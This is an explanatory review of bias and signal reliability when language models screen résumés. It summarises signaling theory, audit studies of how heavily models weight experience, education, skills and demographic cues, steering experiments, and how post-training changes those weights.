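# Bias and signal reliability in language-model résumé screening

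## Résumés as signals and language models as screeners

Résumé screening is the stage of hiring when an employer decides, from written applications alone, whom to consider further. Recruiters used to do this by hand, and later with software that searched for keywords or rejected applicants without a particular degree. In the past few years, employers have begun to use large language models for part of this work. These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to read a passage and write a reply.

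Employers use language models to screen résumés partly because they receive so many applications. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 for its 2024 internship, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), an article that also promotes an AI interviewing product. Language models can also interpret ordinary prose. A filter that looks for "SQL" can miss an applicant who describes years of work on relational databases, but a language model will probably make the connection. How much any person or program can learn about an applicant's ability from a résumé is a separate question.

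### Inferring ability from a résumé

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described hiring as an investment under uncertainty. An employer commits to a wage before learning what the new worker can do, and learning this takes time because jobs need training and contracts run for a while. The employer does see personal data such as education, previous work, race, sex, and perhaps a criminal record. Spence used the word "signal" only for things an applicant can change by spending money, time, or effort, such as education, and called fixed ones, such as race and sex, "indices". Here, a résumé signal is an item on a résumé, such as a degree or years of experience, from which a reader infers how well someone would do the job.

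In Spence's model, a degree can be informative because education costs less productive workers more. In one of his examples, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first kind 1 and the second kind ½, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is less than the 1 available without it whenever *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 whenever *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds, and the employer's belief about education is self-confirming, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both kinds the same, both would choose the same amount and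 the employer would learn nothing. Spence adds that an item can be a signal for some types of job and not for others.

Perfect sorting is a special case. Most résumé items sort people partly, and the usual model for that, which the economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain set out in 1977, treats a signal as true ability plus noise. The noise is everything that moves the signal without reflecting ability: a generous grader, a flattering job title, a lucky first employer. If the noise averages out to zero and has no connection with ability, the employer's best guess about an applicant is

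best guess = (1 − *r*) × average ability + *r* × signal

where

*r* = var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise)).

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of spread, and *r* is the signal's reliability, the share of the signal's variance that reflects true ability rather than noise. The employer can trust the signal fully when *r* is 1, but should ignore it when *r* is 0 and guess the average for everyone.

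For example, if ability in the applicant pool averages 50 with a variance of 100, the noise also has a variance of 100, and one applicant's signal is 70, then *r* is 100/200, or 0.5, and the best guess is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. The employer should believe half of the applicant's 20-point lead over the average. If the noise variance were 300, *r* would fall to 0.25 and the best guess to 55. Even when *r* is 0.5, a fair amount of uncertainty remains. If ability and noise both follow bell curves, two applicants with identical signals will differ in true ability by more than ten points about a third of the time.

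A real résumé contains many overlapping signals. A good degree and a good first job may both reflect the same ability, so the right weight on either depends on the rest of the résumé. Average ability and the reliability of the signals may also differ between groups of applicants, or an employer may believe that they do, in which case the employer will guess differently about the ability of applicants from different groups with identical résumés.

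The quantity *r* describes the world, not the language model. Researchers can find a model's implicit weight on an item, meaning how much its judgement moves when only that item changes, by editing résumés and comparing the outputs. To find out whether the weight is right, they need data on how people went on to perform. A model could give a lot of weight to a very noisy item, and editing résumés would not reveal the mistake.

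### What the model receives and what it returns

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a general design for a language-model screener. In this design, the employer supplies the job requirements, the rules for turning an assessment into a decision, and a list of who may grant exceptions. The applicant supplies the résumé. Besides evidence of qualifications, a résumé usually contains identity cues. These are details, such as a name or an award from a women's engineering society, that suggest race, gender, disability or some other group membership. The applicant can also slip in instructions to the model. The model receives all of this as text.

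The prompt can be quite short. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a standing instruction tells the model that it is a hiring manager screening an application and must answer with one lowercase word, "yes" for a phone screen or "no". The prompt then gives the firm, job title, location and posting date, followed by the candidate's profile as structured data. It doesn't list the job's requirements, so the model has to judge for itself what, for example, an associate or a coordinator needs. The prompt in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is more detailed. It describes the role's requirements, presents two full résumés in random order, and instructs the model to answer "1" or "2".

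Those two prompts ask for different kinds of answer. The form of answer is the decision interface, and Roy and colleagues distinguish six.

| Interface | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | One résumé | Shortlist or reject |
| Ordinal | One résumé | A suitability category from 1 to 5 |
| Scalar | One résumé | A suitability score from 0 to 100 |
| Rubric | One résumé | "Present", "absent" or "unclear" for each chosen qualification |
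| Pairwise | Two résumés | The stronger candidate, or a tie |
| Listwise | Four résumés | A ranking |

Designs vary within each type. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, let the model decline to choose between two résumés, while Wang and colleagues force a choice. The screeners in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) apply a rubric of seven criteria (required skills, experience, seniority, domain, preferred skills, education and evidence), and a fixed procedure combines the results into a match score from 0 to 100. Some of these screeners return a probability for every possible level of each criterion, while the others pick one level.

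A shortlist-or-reject decision can hide differences that a numerical score reveals. Roy and colleagues wrote a résumé for a backend software engineer that met exactly the stated requirements, then removed three required qualifications from one copy and added three preferred ones to another. The model MiniMax-M3 gave the original an average score of 72.0 out of 100, the weaker copy 59.5 and the stronger copy 81.2. When asked to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted all three versions every time. However, the same score can mean different things from different models. The score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer who switches models but keeps the old cut-off therefore changes the hiring standard, possibly without noticing.

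### How many employers use such tools

The most common figure, about 90%, is a poor guide to the use of language models. According to the World Economic Forum article, more than 90% of employers use "some form of automated system" to filter or rank applications. Castleman and colleagues cite that article for "roughly 90%", qualified with "allegedly". Fast Company Middle East writes that the vast majority of companies use AI to screen résumés, citing a figure of more than 90% from a Harvard Business School report.

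The number almost certainly comes from *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, all at companies with at least 50 employees. Of these, 63% said their company used a recruitment management system, which is software for advertising jobs, finding candidates and automating steps such as scoring. The report gives 94% as the share of employers that use the system to filter or rank candidates for middle-skill jobs, and 92% for high-skill jobs. Its summary presents these as shares of all the employers surveyed, but that cannot be right if more than a third of them had no such system. They look like shares of the 63%, which would put the middle-skill figure for everyone surveyed nearer 59% (0.63 × 0.94).

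The survey's date matters even more than the denominator, because it ran in January and February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Much of the filtering that Fuller and colleagues describe uses fixed criteria, such as a required credential or no employment gap longer than six months.

More recent surveys cover AI, and their results differ widely. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, draws on a December 2025 survey. Of the respondents, 27% said their organisation used AI in recruiting and 39% said it used AI somewhere in human resources, while 54% reported no use in human resources and no plans for any that year. AI was used in human resources at 60% of organisations with 5,000 or more employees, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. The respondents came from SHRM's own panel, SHRM did not weight their answers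 to match employers at large, and the report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. "Recruiting" also covers more than screening. A recap from SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening among the common uses, along with writing job postings and matching candidates to jobs.

CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a much higher figure from a survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing tools. Nearly 80% of hiring managers in the survey used AI somewhere in recruitment, but only 6% said that it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. The gap between 27% and 80% is probably partly because the first is a share of organisations and the second a share of managers. Some managers may also use chatbots that their employers never approved, and Castleman and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence of this.

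It is fairly clear that AI is common in recruiting, that large organisations are more likely than small ones to use it in human resources, and that few managers admit to letting it decide largely on its own. There are no reliable figures for how many employers use language models to score or rank résumés. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many use general-purpose models without modification, and note that business secrecy makes good statistics on this hard to get.

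### Base models and what comes after

A general-purpose model "as it comes" has been through several rounds of training. The first produces a base model, which has only been trained to predict the next word across a large body of text. A base model continues documents well but is unreliable at answering questions. Wang and colleagues dropped one small base model from their comparisons because it needed too many retries to produce a valid choice. The later rounds are together called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers to requests. In preference tuning, people or other models rate alternative answers, and training shifts the model towards the higher-rated ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The last two overlap, since the scores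 can come from a program that has learned to predict people's ratings.

None of these training rounds has to involve hiring. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, learned from about 2.15 million instruction examples, roughly 110,000 of which Wang and colleagues count as safety examples. It presumably learned how to handle résumés from general material like this. Wang and colleagues call their finished models "instruction-tuned", but finished models have often been through preference tuning and reinforcement learning as well. Comparing a base model with its finished version therefore measures the effect of post-training as a whole and does not show which round caused a change.

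### Correspondence audits and the human benchmarks

Researchers mostly test whether identity affects a screener's judgement with the correspondence audit, an experiment that submits matched applications differing only in a sign of identity and compares the responses. Labour economists developed it for human employers. An employer who receives the same résumé under two names will notice, so the economists sent out similar résumés and assigned the names at random. A language model can process each application with no memory of the other, so the two can be identical except for the sign of identity. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 such pairs through every model they tested.

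In the classic study of human screeners, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues report this as a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a callback rate of 6.5%. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters ran a much larger version, published in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. Gao and colleagues put its gap at 1.6 points in favour of White names, after adjusting for employer and occupation.

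For an overall picture, researchers tend to turn to a 2023 meta-analysis by Louis Lippens, Siel Vermeiren and Stijn Baert, which pools 169 correspondence experiments from 2005 to 2020 in a number of countries. Wang and colleagues take three response ratios from it, each one group's rate of positive responses divided by the comparison group's:

- 0.68 for Black applicants relative to White ones (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.73);
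- 0.59 for applicants with a disability relative to those without (0.53 to 0.66);
- 1.04 for women relative to men (1.01 to 1.07).

So human employers responded 32% less often to Black applicants and 41% less often to disabled ones, and very slightly more often to women.

These results have become the standard benchmarks for language models, and for race and disability the choice of benchmark matters. Wang and colleagues convert the Kline experiment to a ratio of about 0.91, a far smaller gap than the meta-analysis's 0.68. For disability, a 2018 American experiment by Mason Ameri and colleagues found 26% fewer expressions of interest, rather than 41%. A model that favours one race by 9%, whichever race that is, therefore shows much less bias than the meta-analysis found, but about as much as Kline and colleagues found at large American firms. An audit of this kind isolates the direct demographic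 effect, which is the change in a judgement when only the identity cue changes. It does not measure whether the people who get callbacks are good at the job.

### Percentage points and log odds

Studies in this field report results in two main units. One is the percentage-point gap, which is the difference between two selection rates, so the gap between 9.7% and 6.5% is 3.2 points. This gap is easy to picture, but its meaning depends on the starting rate. A 3-point gap matters much more when employers call back one applicant in fifteen than when they call back half.

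The other unit is log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being picked divided by the chance of not being picked. An even chance has log odds of zero. The attraction is that weights in this unit add up, so a whole résumé comparison fits in one line. In the model that Wang and colleagues use for a choice between candidates A and B,

log odds of picking A = the sum, over all items, of weight × (A's value − B's value).

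The items include years of education, years of experience, skills, group membership, and which résumé came first. If each additional year of experience has a weight of 0.2, three more years add 0.6, regardless of what else is on the résumé.

Raising *e* to the power of a weight converts it to an odds ratio. Wang and colleagues estimate a weight of +0.119 for being a woman in their finished models, and *e* to the power 0.119 is about 1.13, or 13% higher odds. In a forced choice between a man and a woman with otherwise identical résumés, the model picks the woman about 53 times in 100 and the man 47. "Picked 13% more often" and "picked 53% of the time" describe the same result, though the first sounds much larger.

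Wang and colleagues compare such a number with the human ratios, which requires care because an employer in a field experiment could call back both applicants or neither. A forced choice must pick one applicant, so it can reveal a preference too weak to change a yes-or-no decision. The size of the gap also depends on the starting rate. For a screener that says yes to 5% of applicants, the same +0.119 raises the rate only to about 5.6%. A gap of half a percentage point in a yes-or-no audit can therefore reflect the same underlying weight as a gap of six points in a forced choice.

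## How much weight models give to experience, education and skills

If a screener scores a résumé 7.0 with a master's degree and 6.9 with a bachelor's, and nothing else differs, its implicit weight on the master's degree for that résumé is 0.1 points. Researchers usually report an average over many résumés. A weight also needs a unit, such as points per degree or log odds per year. It makes little sense to ask whether a model gives more weight to experience or to grades without specifying how many years of experience and how large a difference in grades.

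### Explanations and real applicant data

Asking a model for its reasons gives some information about how it makes decisions. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models on example decisions that followed randomly chosen attribute weights, such as a preference for small flats with low ceilings. They then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models reported their new weights fairly well, and extra training made the reports more accurate.

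An explanation of a single decision is much noisier. In the statistical model in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026), the chance that a language model mentions an attribute when comparing two applicants depends on both the gap between the applicants, with larger gaps making a mention more likely, and the model's baseline tendency to mention that attribute. A screener that tends to mention certifications and rarely mentions grades will produce explanations full of certifications, regardless of what decides its choices. Combining many explanations reduces the problem. Using 200 synthetic cover letters for a security engineering job, Arnaudo and colleagues recovered every job-relevant attribute they had planted.

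Correlations in real applicant data can also mislead because applicants who have one qualification often have others. Suppose a screener gives one point to anyone with at least five years of experience and ignores degrees. If 80% of applicants with a master's degree have that much experience, compared with 40% of those with a bachelor's, the first group will average 0.8 points and the second 0.4. The screener will appear to give 0.4 points for a master's degree. Researchers can adjust statistically only for differences they have recorded, and résumés also differ in wording, layout, employers and much else.

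Researchers can measure the weight a model gives each attribute by constructing résumés whose attributes vary independently. Suppose a model adds one point for five years of experience and nothing for a degree. If half the résumés with a degree and half of those without one list five years of experience, both groups average 0.5 points, so the difference is zero, which matches the degree's true weight. The method works for any number of attributes. When every level of one attribute appears equally often with every level of the others, the effects of the others average out, and the difference between two group means is the attribute's weight. A full factorial design, which uses every possible combination of levels, also reveals interactions, such as a degree that matters only for applicants without experience.

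Factorial designs grow quickly. Ten attributes with two levels each require 1,024 résumés, which is too many for a human recruiter to evaluate but easy for a language model. Some of these résumés will be unrealistic because they combine attributes that hardly ever occur together, such as a beginner who charges senior rates. An attribute with a large weight may also have little effect on whom a particular employer selects if all of its applicants are alike in that respect.

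### One model scoring freelancers

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) applied this design to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a low-cost Google model, in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They work at Malt, a European freelancer marketplace that uses the model. Their main experiment concerned full-stack developers in France, programmers who build both the visible part of a website and the software behind it.

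Each project brief asked for JavaScript or TypeScript with Node.js and at least five years of experience, and offered €400 a day for six months. The 16 versions of the brief differed in the client's first name, the size of the company, and whether the work was remote or on-site and full-time or part-time. The 10,800 freelancer profiles varied in years of experience (one, five or nine), technical skills, daily rate, degree, reputation on the platform, preferred working arrangements, past employers and first name. The values Hoffmann and colleagues list would give 21,600 profiles, so they may have used only half of the combinations. A balanced half would still let them separate the attributes' effects. Gemini received every profile with every brief (172,800 pairs) and rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10, with a short justification. The researchers ran each pair three times and averaged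 the scores.

They then fitted a simple additive formula:

score = reference score + the sum of the weights for every way in which the profile departs from the reference.

The reference is a strong candidate with a European man's name, a master's degree, five years of experience, the exact skills, the target rate and a high reputation. These are the main weights:

| Departure from the reference profile | Change in score |
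|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skills (Angular instead of Node.js) | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Only one completed project | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on-site | −0.5 |
| Similar skills (NestJS instead of Node.js) | −0.3 |
| Nine years of experience instead of five | +0.07 |
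| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |

Scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so having too little experience lowered a score by about 1.7 standard deviations, and having the lower degree lowered it by about 0.05. Experience in the client's industry added only 0.05 points, and experience at large firms added only 0.04 points.

Reducing a candidate's experience from five years to one lowers the score by 2.25 points, but increasing it from five to nine adds just 0.07. The model seems to treat the client's five-year minimum as a requirement, with almost no credit for exceeding it. Three levels of experience are too few to tell whether the score drops suddenly just below five years or declines steadily.

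The additive formula explained 90% of the variance in scores. A random forest, which can also capture thresholds and interactions, explained 93% on the same data. A list of weights is therefore a good summary of how Gemini scored these profiles. The profiles were tidier than most real résumés, though, which may have made the scoring more regular.

The penalty for low prices is harder to interpret. A client should prefer to pay €300 for the same work, but the model lowered the score for cheap freelancers as well as expensive ones. One of its justifications was that a rate below the offer "may indicate limited experience", even though the profile stated the freelancer's experience. This resembles the reasoning in Spence's model, with price as the signal. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that freelancers may charge less for strategic reasons or because they urgently need money, in which case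 the penalty hurts both sides. The prompt may also be partly responsible, since it asked for the probability of hiring rather than the freelancer's quality. The model may therefore have been predicting that clients would distrust a low price.

The weights also depended on the brief. The model penalised inexperience more heavily when the client was a large firm or the work was full-time, and gave more weight to skills, experience and reputation when the work was remote. In a second experiment with writers of search-optimised web content, the additive formula explained 86.5% of the variance, and skill match mattered much more than it had for developers. Hoffmann and colleagues note that this difference may partly reflect the skills they chose to vary.

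Having the model rank profiles instead of scoring them made a bigger difference. The researchers drew random groups of three profiles, had the model rank each group for the same brief, and compared each attribute's share of the total weight in the two tasks. In ranking, skill match became by far the largest influence, while the shares of experience and reputation fell considerably. The shares of education, past employers, and the gender and ethnicity suggested by first names all rose. This may be because a ranking, like a forced choice, brings out weak preferences. The result is preliminary, and it would be hard to replicate exactly because the appendix repeats the scoring prompt where the ranking prompt should be.

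### Twenty models choosing between two applicants

Hoffmann and colleagues tested one model on two kinds of freelance work. Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. Nine of the models were base models, and the other 20 were finished models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and the research institute AI2. The weights below are averages for the finished models. The base models' weights are much smaller.

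For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 applicant profiles using O\*NET, a US government database of job requirements. They drew education and years of experience from O\*NET's distributions for the occupation. They also drew a level from 0 to 7 for each of the occupation's five most important general skills, and a grade point average (GPA) on the American 4-point scale. If an occupation called for particular technology skills, each profile had a 50% chance of listing all of them and otherwise listed none. The draws were independent, so on average no attribute predicted another.

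The researchers used GPT-4o to help turn these numbers into résumés. It chose a suitable degree field for each level of education and four job titles of increasing seniority for each occupation, then wrote three or four bullet points for each past job describing the applicant's general skills. The researchers made eight versions of every résumé, one for each combination of two genders, two races and two disability statuses. This produced 800 résumés per occupation, from which they sampled 400 pairs, each combining two different underlying profiles. Across the 177 occupations, each model made 70,800 choices, and the 20 finished models made 1,416,000 in total.

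A logit regression on differences estimates the weights in the log-odds formula from the previous section. It finds the weights that best predict which résumé the models picked, given how far the two applicants differed on each item. The last column below converts each weight into the chance of being picked over an otherwise identical applicant.

| Advantage over the other applicant | Weight (log odds) | Chance of being picked |
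|---|---|---|
| One more year of experience | 0.522 | 63% |
| One more year of education | 0.122 | 53% |
| GPA one standard deviation higher | 0.467 | 61% |
| General skills one standard deviation higher | 0.339 | 58% |
| The occupation's technology skills, against none | 0.479 | 62% |

Suppose applicant A has two more years of experience, applicant B has two more years of education, and they are otherwise the same. The log odds of picking A are 2 × 0.522 − 2 × 0.122 = 0.80, which means odds of about 2.23 to 1, or a 69% chance. Four more years of education, roughly the length of an American bachelor's degree, add 0.49 to the log odds, slightly less than the 0.52 added by one more year of work.

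A standard deviation of GPA in these résumés is somewhat less than three-quarters of a grade point, and models give it about as much weight as 3.8 years of education. Education may count for so little because most applicants already had the usual level of education for the job their pair was competing for. The résumés also gave a degree field and dates but apparently not a university, so the small weight on education is weak evidence of how models treat a university's prestige. In a different job-matching study, *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) report that bias related to educational background remains significant.

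The experience weight of 0.522 reflects more than years of experience, because years also determined how many past jobs a résumé showed: one below 2.5 years, two below six, three below 10.5 and four beyond that. An applicant who crosses one of these thresholds gains another job title and several more bullet points about skills. Many real résumés also list more jobs and skills as experience grows, but this link means the attributes were not quite as separate on the page as they were in the data.

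Applicants with no experience did very badly. When Wang and colleagues added a term for them to the regression, its weight was −3.64. The penalty shrinks by 0.095 for each year of education, so it is about −2.1 for a graduate if a bachelor's degree counts as 16 years. A graduate with no experience has about a 5% chance of being picked over one with two years of experience, average general skills and the same grades. Part of the penalty is for missing information, because a résumé without jobs has no bullet points and so also gives the model no evidence of the applicant's general skills.

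For these applicants, the models relied more on the remaining information. The weight on GPA roughly doubled, from 0.48 to 0.92 per standard deviation, and the weight on education rose from 0.13 to 0.23 per year. This shift is appropriate under the theory of signals when one source of information is missing.

The extra term also changes the worked example. It absorbs the large penalty for having no experience, so the weight on each further year falls from 0.522 to 0.403, while the weight on education rises slightly to 0.133. Applicant A's chance drops from 69% to 63%. The 63% figure is probably the better guide when both applicants have worked before, because the 69% figure averages over all pairs, including those in which an applicant has never had a job.

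The experience weight of 0.403 is an average over very different jobs. The weight was smaller in better-paid occupations, falling by about 0.11 for each standard deviation of log hourly wages. Applicants for those jobs tend to have longer careers, so this may just reflect diminishing returns, with the tenth year of experience counting for less than the second. Gemini's scores for freelancers showed more extreme diminishing returns.

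Wang and colleagues also used two flexible machine-learning methods to check whether the straight-line formula distorted the results. The experience weight hardly changed, at 0.54 with one method and 0.47 with the other. The education weight fell to about 0.08 with both, and the technology skills weight fell to 0.32 and 0.20. The finding that experience counts for much more than education, year for year, therefore looks solid, but the exact weights on education and technology skills are less certain.

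The fit was also much looser than for Gemini's scores. McFadden's pseudo-R², the standard measure of fit for this kind of regression, was 0.29, or 0.37 with the extra term. It isn't comparable with the 90% for Gemini, because it measures how well a formula predicts individual either-or choices, and because the regression used one set of weights for 20 different models. The weights of any one model an employer uses are likely to differ from the average.

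In both experiments, the models gave a lot of weight to experience and little to the level of education. The experiments can't settle how experience compares with having the right skills. Hoffmann and colleagues included freelancers whose technical skills did not fit the project, but every applicant in Wang and colleagues' experiment had a background in the right occupation. Neither experiment can show whether experience deserves so much weight.

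### An internal "expertise" direction

Implicit weights show how a model's output depends on its input, but not how the model produces that output. The model may use the résumé to estimate how competent the applicant is and then base its decision on that estimate. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an estimate inside three small open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B).

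A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Fuentes and Mueller recorded the activations for sentences where someone claims expertise ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and for sentences where someone admits to being a beginner. Subtracting the average for the beginner sentences from the average for the expert sentences gives a direction in the space of activations. The further a text's activations lie along this direction, the more expertise the model supposedly attributes to the person.

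To test whether the direction affects hiring, the researchers gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, each under four different names, and asked for a yes or no. They then repeated the test with the same résumés while adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction in the models' activations, a technique called steering.

| Model | Hiring rate without steering | Expertise added | Expertise subtracted |
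|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.6% | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.3% | 98.9% | 41.2% |

The direction can clearly change hiring decisions, at least from acceptance to rejection, but whether it normally explains them is more doubtful. If the models hired people for their expertise, the résumés they accepted should lie further along the direction than those they rejected. This was true for the Gemma models, but the gap was tiny (35.07 against 34.84 in the smaller model). For Llama, the rejected résumés often lay further along. However, Llama rejected only 21 of 444 applications, and since each résumé appeared four times, the rejections could come from as few as six résumés.

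Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on attributes such as adaptability and teamwork, but their steering results support this only modestly. Subtracting a "collaboration" direction lowered Llama's hiring rate to 85.4%, a much smaller drop than subtracting the expertise direction caused.

They also built a direction for "experience", which was quite different from the one for expertise. In both Gemma models, the accepted résumés lay slightly less far along the experience direction than the rejected ones. So a model with a large implicit weight on years of experience may be responding more directly to the length of the work history, rather than inferring expertise from it and rewarding that. Fuentes and Mueller did not vary years of experience in their hiring test, so this is a guess.

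The paper's main result is that demographic details can shift a model's internal estimate of expertise even when its behaviour barely changes. This result comes mainly from a test, separate from the hiring test, in which users asked career questions and mentioned details such as their race or income. In the hiring test, hiring rates did not differ significantly by the race or gender that a name suggested. The main text concludes that the internal signals did differ between groups, but the appendix reports no significant differences in them.

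### Comparisons with human recruiters

The clean way to test whether human recruiters use similar weights is to give people and models the same résumés with independently varied attributes. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, though several studies come close. Hoffmann and colleagues explain how to do one but did not recruit any people.

In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and eight trained students rated 736 real résumés from 1 to 5 on four items. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the students' was 0.57 for work experience, 0.41 for education, 0.38 for skills and 0.34 for certifications. GPT-4 tended to rate skills higher than the students did and certifications lower. On a sample of 60 résumés, the students' ratings agreed closely with those of three industry experts.

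Some of the disagreement was about how to use the scale. When a job required no certifications and the applicant had none, people gave a 3 and GPT-4 gave a 1. In other cases the model misjudged what was relevant. It treated a construction safety certificate as unrelated to managing projects at a construction company, and gave it a 2 where a person gave it a 4. Both kinds of disagreement affect the item scores before any weighting. A model and a recruiter could both give experience half the weight and still choose different people because they scored the applicants' experience differently.

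*Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) compared Claude, GPT and Gemini with three human recruitment experts and reported markedly different patterns of weighting. Three experts are too few to represent recruiters in general.

Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025), in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, hired 277 recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two applicants for each of ten jobs, and ran agents based on GPT-4o-mini on the same pairs. They scored each recruiter and agent on how closely their choices resembled the AI's typical choices. The recruiters' scores were much closer to those of agents that tossed a coin than to those of ordinary AI agents. A mixture of 89% coin-tossers and 11% ordinary AI agents best matched the distribution of the recruiters' scores. However, the two applicants in each pair had roughly equal education and experience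 by design, so near-random choices are reasonable, and we can't tell from this result how the recruiters would choose if the applicants' qualifications really differed.

The closest human comparison for weights on particular items comes from an experiment that did not include language-model screeners. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, a study with funding from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of fictitious CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience and asked whom they would invite to an interview. Listing AI skills raised an applicant's chances of being invited by about 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the occupation. If the two applicants were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, this is a weight of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 in log odds. The finished models' weight on technology skills, 0.479, is near the middle of that range.

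Recruiters and models also seem to trade off skills against education in similar ways. Recruiters treated AI skills as partly or fully making up for a lower level of education, and the models weighted a full set of technology skills about as heavily as four years of education. The comparison is rough because the skills were different and Stephany and colleagues covered only three occupations: office assistants, graphic designers and software engineers. They also gave older and younger applicants similar amounts of relevant experience, so their results don't show whether recruiters, like the models, give experience the most weight.

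## Whether post-training changes the weights

A language model that screens résumés has normally been through post-training, so the weight it gives each attribute could come from the original training text or from what its developers did afterwards. Wang and colleagues argue that post-training greatly increases the influence of race, gender and disability on hiring choices. Their results do show an increase, but the influence of experience, grades and skills rises by a similar factor, as one would expect if post-training mainly made the models choose less randomly.

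### Ten pairs of base and finished models

Wang and colleagues compared ten finished models with their base models. Five of the pairs are Qwen, three are Llama and two are Olmo. They did not include GPT or Gemini models because the base versions are not public. The two models in each pair share an architecture, so Wang and colleagues treat any difference between them as the effect of post-training. Each résumé stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status in a short block near the top.

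Wang and colleagues then show that the post-trained models respond much more to qualifications, with weights 235% to 352% higher. The weights on identity also grow, by 396% for being a woman and 413% for being Black, both of which help an applicant. The penalty for a disability grows by 152%. They conclude that post-training amplifies the role of identity unequally, helping two historically disadvantaged groups and hurting a third.

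| Difference between the applicants | Weight in base models | Weight in finished models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| GPA one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
| General skills one standard deviation higher | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |
| The occupation's technology skills, against none | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |
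| Woman, against man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| Black, against White | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
| Disability, against none | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |

An increase of 396% makes the weight about five times as large. All weights are in log odds, and all the increases are statistically significant.

The comparison supports a causal claim about post-training as a whole. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect more specifically to "alignment", by which they mean training a model to conform to human norms and preferences. But post-training also includes a lot of training in following instructions, writing code and solving mathematics problems, any of which could change how a model answers a question about two résumés.

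### Why a less random model has larger weights

A regression on choices can't separate how much a model values something from how randomly it chooses. Suppose a model gives each applicant a value, and its choice depends on the difference between the two values and on some randomness *s*:

log odds of picking A = (A's value − B's value) / *s*

The regression recovers each weight divided by *s*, not the weight itself. If a year of experience is worth 1 and being a woman is worth 0.3, the regression finds 0.1 and 0.03 when *s* is 10, and 0.4 and 0.12 when *s* falls to 2.5. Both estimates quadruple, although the underlying weights have not changed. Statisticians describe such weights as identified only up to scale. The invented numbers here are quite close to the real ones in the table.

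There are good reasons to expect *s* to fall in post-training. A base model may not treat the prompt as a question that needs a considered answer. In the base models, the applicants' qualifications barely predicted who got picked (a pseudo-R² of about zero, against 0.29 for the full set of 20 finished models).

Software settings may also contribute. The software divides the log odds of the possible answers by a setting called temperature before drawing one, so halving the temperature doubles every weight in a choice between "1" and "2". Wang and colleagues ran every model at its default settings, which can differ between a base model and its finished version.

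Dividing one weight by another removes *s*, because it appears in both. Wang and colleagues don't report these ratios, but they follow from the published coefficients by simple division. Here is what each group membership is worth in years of experience:

| | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Being Black | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Having a disability | −0.37 | −0.22 |

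Measured in months of experience, the advantages for women and Black applicants hardly change after post-training, while the disability penalty shrinks by about 40%. A disabled applicant needed roughly four and a half months of extra experience to match an otherwise identical applicant without a disability when a base model was choosing, but less than three months when a post-trained model was.

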